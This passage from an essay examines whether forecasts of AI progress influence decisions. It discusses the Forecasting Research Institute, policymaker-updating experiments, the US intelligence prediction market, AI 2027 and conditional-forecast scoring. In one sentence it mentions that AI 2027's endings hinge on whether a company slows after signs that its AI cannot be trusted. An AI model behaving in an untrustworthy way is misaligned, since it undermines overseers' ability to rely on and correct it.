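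Even proof that forecasting influenced decisions wouldn't show that it improved them. One reader objected that superforecasters put the risk of human extinction from AI far too low, so the institute might have made companies' safety policies worse. The institute's head replied that its work on those policies mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and domain experts tend to agree. But the two groups also agreed in their forecasts about the virology test, and both were wrong by years.

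He conceded that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, and said this had disappointed him. He thought documenting the error was useful, but that identifying which experts to trust would be much more helpful. The institute is trying to do this with LEAP. Until it succeeds, a client who plans around the panel's median forecast may prepare too late for new capabilities.

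He compared the institute to think tanks and to organisations such as Our World in Data, which publishes statistics for general use. Their benefits are spread so widely that they are hard to measure. The comparison is sensible but doesn't provide the missing evidence. He admitted that most attempts to evaluate such organisations had disappointed him too. He also pointed to citations in the International AI Safety Report, RAND reports and leading newspapers. Citations show that people notice the research, but they may misread it, as many did with LEAP's 23% figure for rapid progress.

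Another reader said that little of the defence would remain without AI, so forecasting should have to compete with other spending on AI safety, a higher standard than being better than nothing. The institute's head broadly agreed. He argued that with billions of dollars going into AI policy, spending a small fraction on measuring and predicting AI's progress was justified, but he was still uncertain whether forecasting research would have enough impact.

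### A grant programme partly inspired by the XPT

The clearest public example of a forecast affecting a funding decision is Open Philanthropy's request for proposals for better AI benchmarks. The institute's head says two results from the XPT helped inspire it. Participants predicted that AI would reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. Open Philanthropy told the institute that the XPT had played a role, and cited the tournament in its public description of the programme.

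This is much better evidence than a confidential claim, but nobody has said what Open Philanthropy would have done without the XPT, and anyone following the MATH record could see that existing tests were becoming too easy. Open Philanthropy also funded the institute and already believed in forecasting, so the case is weak evidence of whether a sceptical government department would have paid attention.

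The forecasts didn't need to be very accurate to be useful here. Superforecasters were right that the benchmarks would soon be too easy, but badly wrong about how soon, and a better forecast would have made new benchmarks seem more urgent. The finding about disagreement didn't depend on accuracy, so a survey with no scoring could have produced it.

The programme's value is a separate question, which depends on whether the new benchmarks helped anyone. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Forecasting Benchmark* describes a $100,000 grant to the institute, apparently made through the same request, to work with Steinhardt's laboratory on a test of how well language models forecast.

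People do act on other AI forecasts. The institute's head noted that AI 2027 and Amodei's predictions have affected careers and public debate. But both became influential before anyone could check whether they were right, so accuracy can't explain their influence.

### Forecasting as a way to find talent

Some defenders argued that forecasting is worth funding even if nobody uses the forecasts, because it identifies capable people. They gave three main examples. Joel Becker, another former top trader on Manifold, joined METR and worked on its trial of AI tools for programmers. Eli Lifland helped write AI 2027. Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and later the AI policy institute IAPS.

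A sceptic asked whether forecasting had given any of them an opportunity they would otherwise have missed. Talented people who enjoy forecasting might do just as well without it, and nobody listed the top forecasters who went on to do nothing notable. Becker's case is also weak evidence about Open Philanthropy's grants, because the funder said in 2024 that it had not supported Manifold.

In a fourth, more convincing example, a lawyer said he could never have worked with Epoch AI if he hadn't been one of the best forecasters on Metaculus, which Open Philanthropy did fund. The sceptic objected that getting forecasting work through a forecasting record proves little. The lawyer replied that most of his report, on how fast robot production could grow, was research rather than prediction.

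The trader agreed that forecasting is an acceptable way to find talent but said few people had used it for this. The hedge fund Bridgewater may be doing so. It has paid for a Metaculus contest three years running and reportedly contacts the top contestants. Some of the leading students have received internships, though the lawyer didn't know whether their forecasts had helped. Bridgewater could find out by comparing these interns' performance with that of interns who had similar grades and interviews but had never entered the contest.

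## When governments and AI companies use outside forecasts

The dispute over grants was about whether forecasts improve decisions, and there is much less evidence on that than on their accuracy. Researchers have run randomised experiments on how officials respond to research findings, but apparently none on how officials respond to forecasts of AI. The US intelligence services collected about 190,000 forecasts from their own staff and contractors over ten years and hardly used them. Outside forecasts of AI have reached a US vice-president, an international scientific report and leading AI companies, but it is rarely possible to show that they changed a decision.

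### Brazilian mayors and tax letters

In late 2016, newly elected and re-elected mayors went to Brasília for a convention run by an association of Brazilian municipalities. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, used the convention to test whether research findings change what governments do. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session, where a local instructor presented studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent such reminders. The interviewers didn't know which mayors had been invited.

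In the group without invitations, 32% of municipalities sent reminders. Attending the session raised the chance by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, and they were younger and better educated than the rest, so comparing them directly with everyone else would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't, and in effect calculated

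$$\text{effect of attending}=\frac{\text{difference between invited and uninvited mayors}}{\text{share of invited mayors who attended}}$$

The invitation itself therefore raised adoption by only about four points. The estimated effect of attending has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about zero to 21 points.

The study by Hjort and colleagues is still the best evidence that telling a political leader about research can change a policy. But they chose an easy case, since reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and mayors had already said they wanted more revenue. They also can't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well.

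In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then learn what a study had found by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, so they valued the information. After seeing a result, they moved their estimates roughly a third of the way towards it, although about a quarter didn't change theirs at all.

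### How officials treat uncertainty

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked at whether officials interpret evidence correctly. They recruited government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, mainly at workshops run by two development banks, where 162 of 526 eligible people completed the survey. Each participant estimated how likely different sizes of a programme's effect were, saw new results, and then estimated again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied how good and how precise the results were.

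Someone whose belief has variance $v_0^2$ and who sees a study with variance $v_1^2$ should move this fraction of the way towards the study's result:

$$k=\frac{v_0^2}{v_0^2+v_1^2}$$

Someone whose belief has a variance of 4 should move 80% of the way towards a precise study with a variance of 1, but only 20% of the way towards a vague one with a variance of 16. Vivalt and Coville found that people distinguished too little between precise and vague results, and moved further for good news than for bad. Together, these errors could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than they should, with a 95% range 31% too narrow. Government officials were no more biased than researchers, but they started more optimistic and more certain, despite reporting that they knew less about the programmes.

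Hjort and colleagues found no preference for good news among the Brazilian officials, so that bias may not be general. The two teams' findings on precision are more alike. The Brazilian officials paid more attention to large studies than to small ones, but probably less than they should have.

Neither team tested forecasts of future events. But if officials treat forecasts the same way, AI forecasts will cause particular trouble, because an honest range for when advanced AI will arrive can cover decades. An official who hears "2047" and mostly ignores the range will plan for a date the forecasters never meant as firm. Vivalt and Coville's participants handled uncertainty better when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals. Showing officials a forecaster's past scores might help similarly, but nobody seems to have tried it.

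### Whether accuracy or confidence persuades

Some experiments, mostly on students, have tested how an adviser's past accuracy affects their influence. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 377 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs. Each participant got advice from a fictional adviser and could then change their guess. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was right and whether they sounded sure. They also varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser had been.

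The table shows how far people moved from their own guess towards the advice, where 100% means adopting it completely:

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser | Accurate adviser | Inaccurate adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% | 82% | 53% |
| None | 93% | 60% | 77% | 79% |
| Available at a price | 77% | 54% | No clear difference | No clear difference |

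When feedback was free, an adviser's influence clearly depended on accuracy and not on confidence. Without feedback, the reverse was true. The result for paid feedback is the most worrying, because people could have checked the advice but only 44% ever bought feedback. They were less likely to buy it if the adviser sounded sure (35%) than doubtful (53%). Confidence therefore made the advice more persuasive and also discouraged people from checking it.

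Advisers who compete for customers may learn to be overconfident. In the experiments reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, overconfidence helped advisers sell their advice, and competition made them more overconfident.

Nobody can yet check forecasts for 2030 or 2050, so everybody is in the same position as the participants who got no feedback. Ministers have staff who can check forecasts that have resolved, but an official would have to spend hours finding the questions, outcomes and scores. The experiment suggests that publishing simple scores for past AI forecasts should help accurate forecasters gain influence relative to those who are merely confident. It can't show how much this would help in a ministry, because setting AI policy is very different from guessing a stranger's weight.

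### The market that US analysts ignored

US intelligence agencies had accuracy scores for their internal prediction market but still made little use of its forecasts. The market, which Good Judgment's volunteers competed against, opened in 2010. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on it. One official interviewed for the paper estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its whole life.

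None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use results from Good Judgment's polls in a finished report, although the project's training course did circulate among analysts.

Nobody wanted to run the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which advises the director of national intelligence, took responsibility for getting the forecasts into analysts' work, then handed the market back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that their job was to develop new methods, not to operate a finished service. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

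To find out why analysts hadn't used the forecasts, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the programmes. They sorted the answers into five explanations:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no career reason to use the forecasts | 60% |
| Little interest in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| Not knowing that the forecasts were accurate | 48% |
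| Difficulty of use, or not understanding how the forecasts were made | 8% |

These percentages are rough because the interviewers asked how future forecasting projects could become permanent, rather than why the old ones failed. They also counted an explanation if any one of the three authors saw it in an answer. Still, about half of the interviewees thought better publicity about accuracy would have helped, and slightly more pointed to problems that publicity wouldn't solve. For example, an analyst who has spent twenty years becoming an authority on Iran gains little by quoting a crowd, especially if the crowd disagrees with the analyst.

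Some analysts may also have had a good reason to hold back. The study comparing the market with written reports found that the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the truth on average, but Mandel showed that the comparison was doubtful. He added that analysts writing reports are under far more pressure to justify themselves than people trading points, so working conditions, rather than the market, might explain the difference.

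FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence*, a US policy proposal, also blames internal politics. It urges the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to resume crowd forecasting as a complement to ordinary analysis.

### INFER, RAND and Cosmic Bazaar

The intelligence market was one of many US forecasting programmes. In *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) list 14 government programmes since 1994, of which 11 had closed by the end of 2021. Several were research projects that were always going to end, so closure doesn't mean they failed. But Ciocca and colleagues say some programmes advanced the science without a clear user in mind and did too little to explain their results to potential users.

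In 2003 the military research agency DARPA proposed a market in which people would bet on events in world politics, but it shut the project down later that year after a political outcry about gambling on national security. By contrast, a CIA programme that uses statistical models to predict political instability had been running since 1994. It may have lasted partly because it covers one kind of question that the agency always needs answered.

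Good Judgment's forecasting tournaments also had at least one willing user outside the intelligence services, the State Department's bureau for international narcotics and law enforcement, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2017).

In autumn 2021, the National Intelligence Council announced that it would try crowd forecasting again, with a platform called INFER. In June 2022, while INFER was still being developed, Ciocca and colleagues advised the council to keep it in a central office, use polls instead of a market, and write probabilities into the rules for analysts' reports. It is unclear how much any government department relied on INFER. Its successor is now at RAND, outside the government, and its clearest user is RAND itself, whose president paid for a forecasting platform to inform RAND's own research. RAND's Sarma and colleagues wrote in 2026 that decision-makers have underused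 forecasts, and they think only coordination by senior officials is likely to change this.

Ciocca and colleagues are much more positive about Cosmic Bazaar, a platform on which British officials forecast world events. They call it a success and treat it as proof that a government can adopt crowd forecasting. They had some reason to want a success story, since their research centre had backed a new US platform and Open Philanthropy had paid for their paper. A platform could also be called a success because hundreds of officials forecast on it, even if it never changed a minister's mind. There seems to be no public list of decisions that Cosmic Bazaar has influenced, though any such list would probably be secret because the platform is an intelligence tool.

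### AI forecasts with known readers

Outside forecasts of AI have had some prominent readers. The table separates what these readers are known to have done from whether the forecasters had a record of accuracy on AI at the time:

| Forecast or research | Reader | What is known publicly | Was there already a record on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | US Vice-President JD Vance | He read it | A partial one |
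| Forecasting Research Institute surveys and tournaments | International AI Safety Report | It cites them | Not by the first full edition |
| The institute's work on biological and cyber risks | AI companies | The institute says it affected their decisions | Little |
| The institute's contest between people and AI systems | Senior US national security officials | The institute reports interest | No, only on forecasting in general |

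AI 2027 reached the top of the US government fastest. It came out in April 2025, and in May Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. No public account seems to connect it with a decision by the administration. Vance made the remark long before anyone had graded the scenario's accuracy. A 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, gave readers some reason to take him seriously, but few officials would have checked it line by line.

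The scenario also had an advantage over a list of probabilities because it explained how one event might lead to another. It has two endings, depending on whether the leading company slows down after finding signs that its AI can't be trusted. But a detailed story can sound more certain than its authors are. One of them thought there was a four in five chance that progress would be slower, and a busy reader could easily miss that.

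Independent AI forecasters also contribute to policy discussions by giving feedback on policy research. Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo and Cotra for their feedback on RAND's report, which advises US government agencies. This shows that policy researchers consult these forecasters, but it doesn't show which of the report's recommendations their feedback influenced.

The Forecasting Research Institute has a more official readership. Its head says it has presented its work to the Congressional Budget Office, the US government's centre for AI standards and the UK's technology department. Outsiders can more easily confirm the International AI Safety Report's citations. But the report's first full edition, in January 2025, gave no probabilities for how fast AI would advance, so citing forecasts didn't lead to adopting any. The institute also hadn't yet published the XPT's accuracy results,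 so any citations in that edition must have rested on the institute's methods and reputation, or on its having asked more experts than anyone else.

The institute's work with AI companies probably comes closest to real decisions. These companies publish policies on which model abilities should trigger which safeguards. To set those thresholds sensibly, a company needs to know how much an ability raises the danger and how much a safeguard reduces it. In the institute's study of biological risk, experts estimated both, and their estimates implied that safeguards would remove most of the added danger.

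The institute's head believes this kind of work has affected important decisions, but the details are confidential. One sceptical reader replied that the companies have weak policies, or put profit ahead of them when it matters, and would probably have behaved the same way without any forecasts. Outsiders cannot check either claim.

The clearest checkable forecast in that study, the date when AI would match top virologists on a written test, was at least five years too late. The error may have done less harm to a safety policy based on a threshold than it would have done to one based on a timetable, because a rule such as "add these safeguards once a model passes this test" applies whenever a model passes. But the company still needs to have the safeguards ready by then, and a forecast of "after 2030" would have given it little reason to hurry.

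Interest in ForecastBench did follow evidence of accuracy. The institute's results suggested that AI systems might match the best human forecasters within about a year, and its head says this caught the attention of senior US national security officials. But their interest doesn't show that the results influenced a decision, and the scores were for forecasts on many subjects, not for forecasts of AI.

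### What seems to get a forecast used

Apart from the experiment with Brazilian mayors, the evidence is a few cases that differ in many ways at once. It can suggest what helps, but it can't show how much each factor matters, and almost every factor has a counterexample.

Decision-makers seem more likely to use a forecast when they asked the question. The State Department bureau took part in forecasting for its own purposes, and Coefficient Giving commissioned forecasts from the institute to guide particular grants, whereas the intelligence market produced answers for no particular decision-maker. But a request may not be necessary if the work addresses a problem the reader already worries about. No official asked for AI 2027, and the Brazilian mayors hadn't asked about reminder letters.

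A forecast is also easier to use if it compares the available choices. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials who are given a 20% chance of some event learn little about whether they could change it. They recommend asking how the forecast differs under different policies, and the institute's head says decision-makers often find such conditional forecasts the most helpful. The institute's work on safeguards fits this advice. But the XPT's unconditional forecasts that AI would soon outgrow existing benchmarks still helped inspire a grant programme, because the remedy was obvious once someone believed them.

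People disagree more about the value of giving reasons. De Neufville argues that a probability alone is mostly useful to academics who study accuracy, because decision-makers need to know why an event is likely and what would make it less likely. The institute's head thinks forecasts work best alongside detailed research. The success of AI 2027 supports both views. But only 8% of the US officials named difficulty of use or a lack of transparency as an obstacle to using the intelligence market. Perhaps explanations attract readers who weren't looking for a forecast, while analysts inside an agency have stronger motives for ignoring forecasts than a lack of explanation.

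Official reports need sources with credentials. The institute's head says government reports can't easily cite forecasts from open platforms, though he thinks this may be unfortunate. The institute therefore surveys the kinds of experts policymakers already consult. This makes its work easier to cite but not more accurate, and those experts have usually underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Credentials may matter less for being read than for being cited, since Vance read AI 2027, which had no institutional backing.

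Mayors in Brazil heard the findings at a good time, a few weeks before starting a four-year term. The experiment didn't include mayors in the middle of a term, so it can't show how much the timing helped. Good timing is clearly not sufficient, since the intelligence market offered fresh forecasts every day for a decade. Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which events should lead officials to reconsider a plan. For example, officials who assume that advanced AI is far away could agree to revisit their plan once AI automates more than half of AI research. Forecasters would then at least not need to reach a minister at the right time.

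Finally, someone trusted has to deliver the forecast. The mayors' own association and researchers from well-known universities ran the Brazilian session, and Hjort and colleagues warn that the same findings might have had less effect coming from a think tank or a newspaper. The intelligence market had no permanent sponsor. The National Intelligence Council backed it for a time, but that didn't get analysts to use it. A respected intermediary may not help if it is reluctant to take on the role.

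Officials might also learn more by making forecasts than by receiving them. Harford argues that forecasting is often valuable for the process itself, which brings experts and decision-makers together to think carefully about what could happen. He cites research by Tetlock and others which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Buying a forecast can't provide this benefit, although outsiders would find it hard to tell whether taking part led to better decisions.

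### Why conditional forecasts are hard to score

Officials say they want forecasts of what would happen under a particular policy, but these are the hardest to check because they never resolve if the government doesn't adopt the policy. If a forecaster answers 60 such questions about policies that each have a 20% chance of adoption, only about 12 answers will be scored. The forecaster also has little reason to think hard about policies that nobody expects to pass, because those answers will probably never be scored.

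Even an accurate conditional forecast may not describe what the policy does. Governments often act because they see trouble coming, so bad outcomes can follow a good policy. In this invented example, a government is more likely to require safety tests for AI models if there have been warning signs:

| Situation | Chance of this situation | Chance that the government requires tests | Chance of a serious incident with tests | Chance without tests |
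|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 20% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| No warning signs | 80% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

Tests cut the danger by a third in both situations. But most of the cases in which the government requires them are dangerous ones. The chance of a serious incident, given that it requires tests, is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.8\times 0.20+0.8\times 0.1\times 0.02}{0.2\times 0.8+0.8\times 0.1}=14\%$$

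The same calculation gives 4.4% if the government doesn't require tests. A forecaster who reported 14% and 4.4% would be perfectly calibrated and score well. A minister who took the difference between those figures as the effect of testing would conclude that tests triple the danger, and might cancel a policy that works.

To estimate the effect, the forecaster has to compare like with like. If $w$ stands for the situation, the chance of an incident when the government imposes a policy regardless of the situation is

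$$\sum_w P(w)\,P(\text{incident}\mid\text{policy},w)$$

This comes to 5.6% with tests and 8.4% without them. The method works only if the forecaster lists every important factor that affects both the policy and the outcome. It also fails if the list includes something the policy causes. For example, if tests prevent incidents by making companies more careful, a forecaster who holds companies' carefulness fixed will wrongly conclude that tests have no effect.

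Randomised trials avoid the problem, because chance decides who gets the policy. Forecasters can predict the difference between the two groups, and their predictions can then be checked against the result. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in both METR's trial of programmers and the trial of novices in a biology laboratory. That is a poor record for forecasts of cause and effect, but it covers only two trials. Most national AI policies can't be randomised.

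### How well AI systems handle conditional questions

Several firms that sell AI forecasts, including FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, already offer conditional forecasts. Good scores on ordinary questions don't prove these are reliable. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what the condition meant.

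By autumn 2026, experts at the institute expected the systems to improve gradually, but thought they were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The experts wouldn't guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average intelligent person. A new benchmark should give a clearer answer within a few months.

One obvious advantage of AI systems is that they can work through many more scenarios than human forecasters. Allowing for ten yes-or-no factors means considering up to $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations. No human team would do this for a single policy question, but an AI system can do it with some extra computing. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. Even checking every combination won't help if the most important factor isn't among the ten.

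The institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure what that decision caused. Forecasting a game is much easier than forecasting a country. But if AI systems are far worse at causal questions than at ordinary ones even in Freeciv, governments would have good reason to distrust their answers about real policies.

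AI systems, like most human forecasters, have tended to underestimate AI progress, which also makes them harder to use for questions about AI policy. The institute's experts say that telling a system to assume fast progress before asking which policies would help doesn't yet correct this. The system raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what else would be different if progress were fast.
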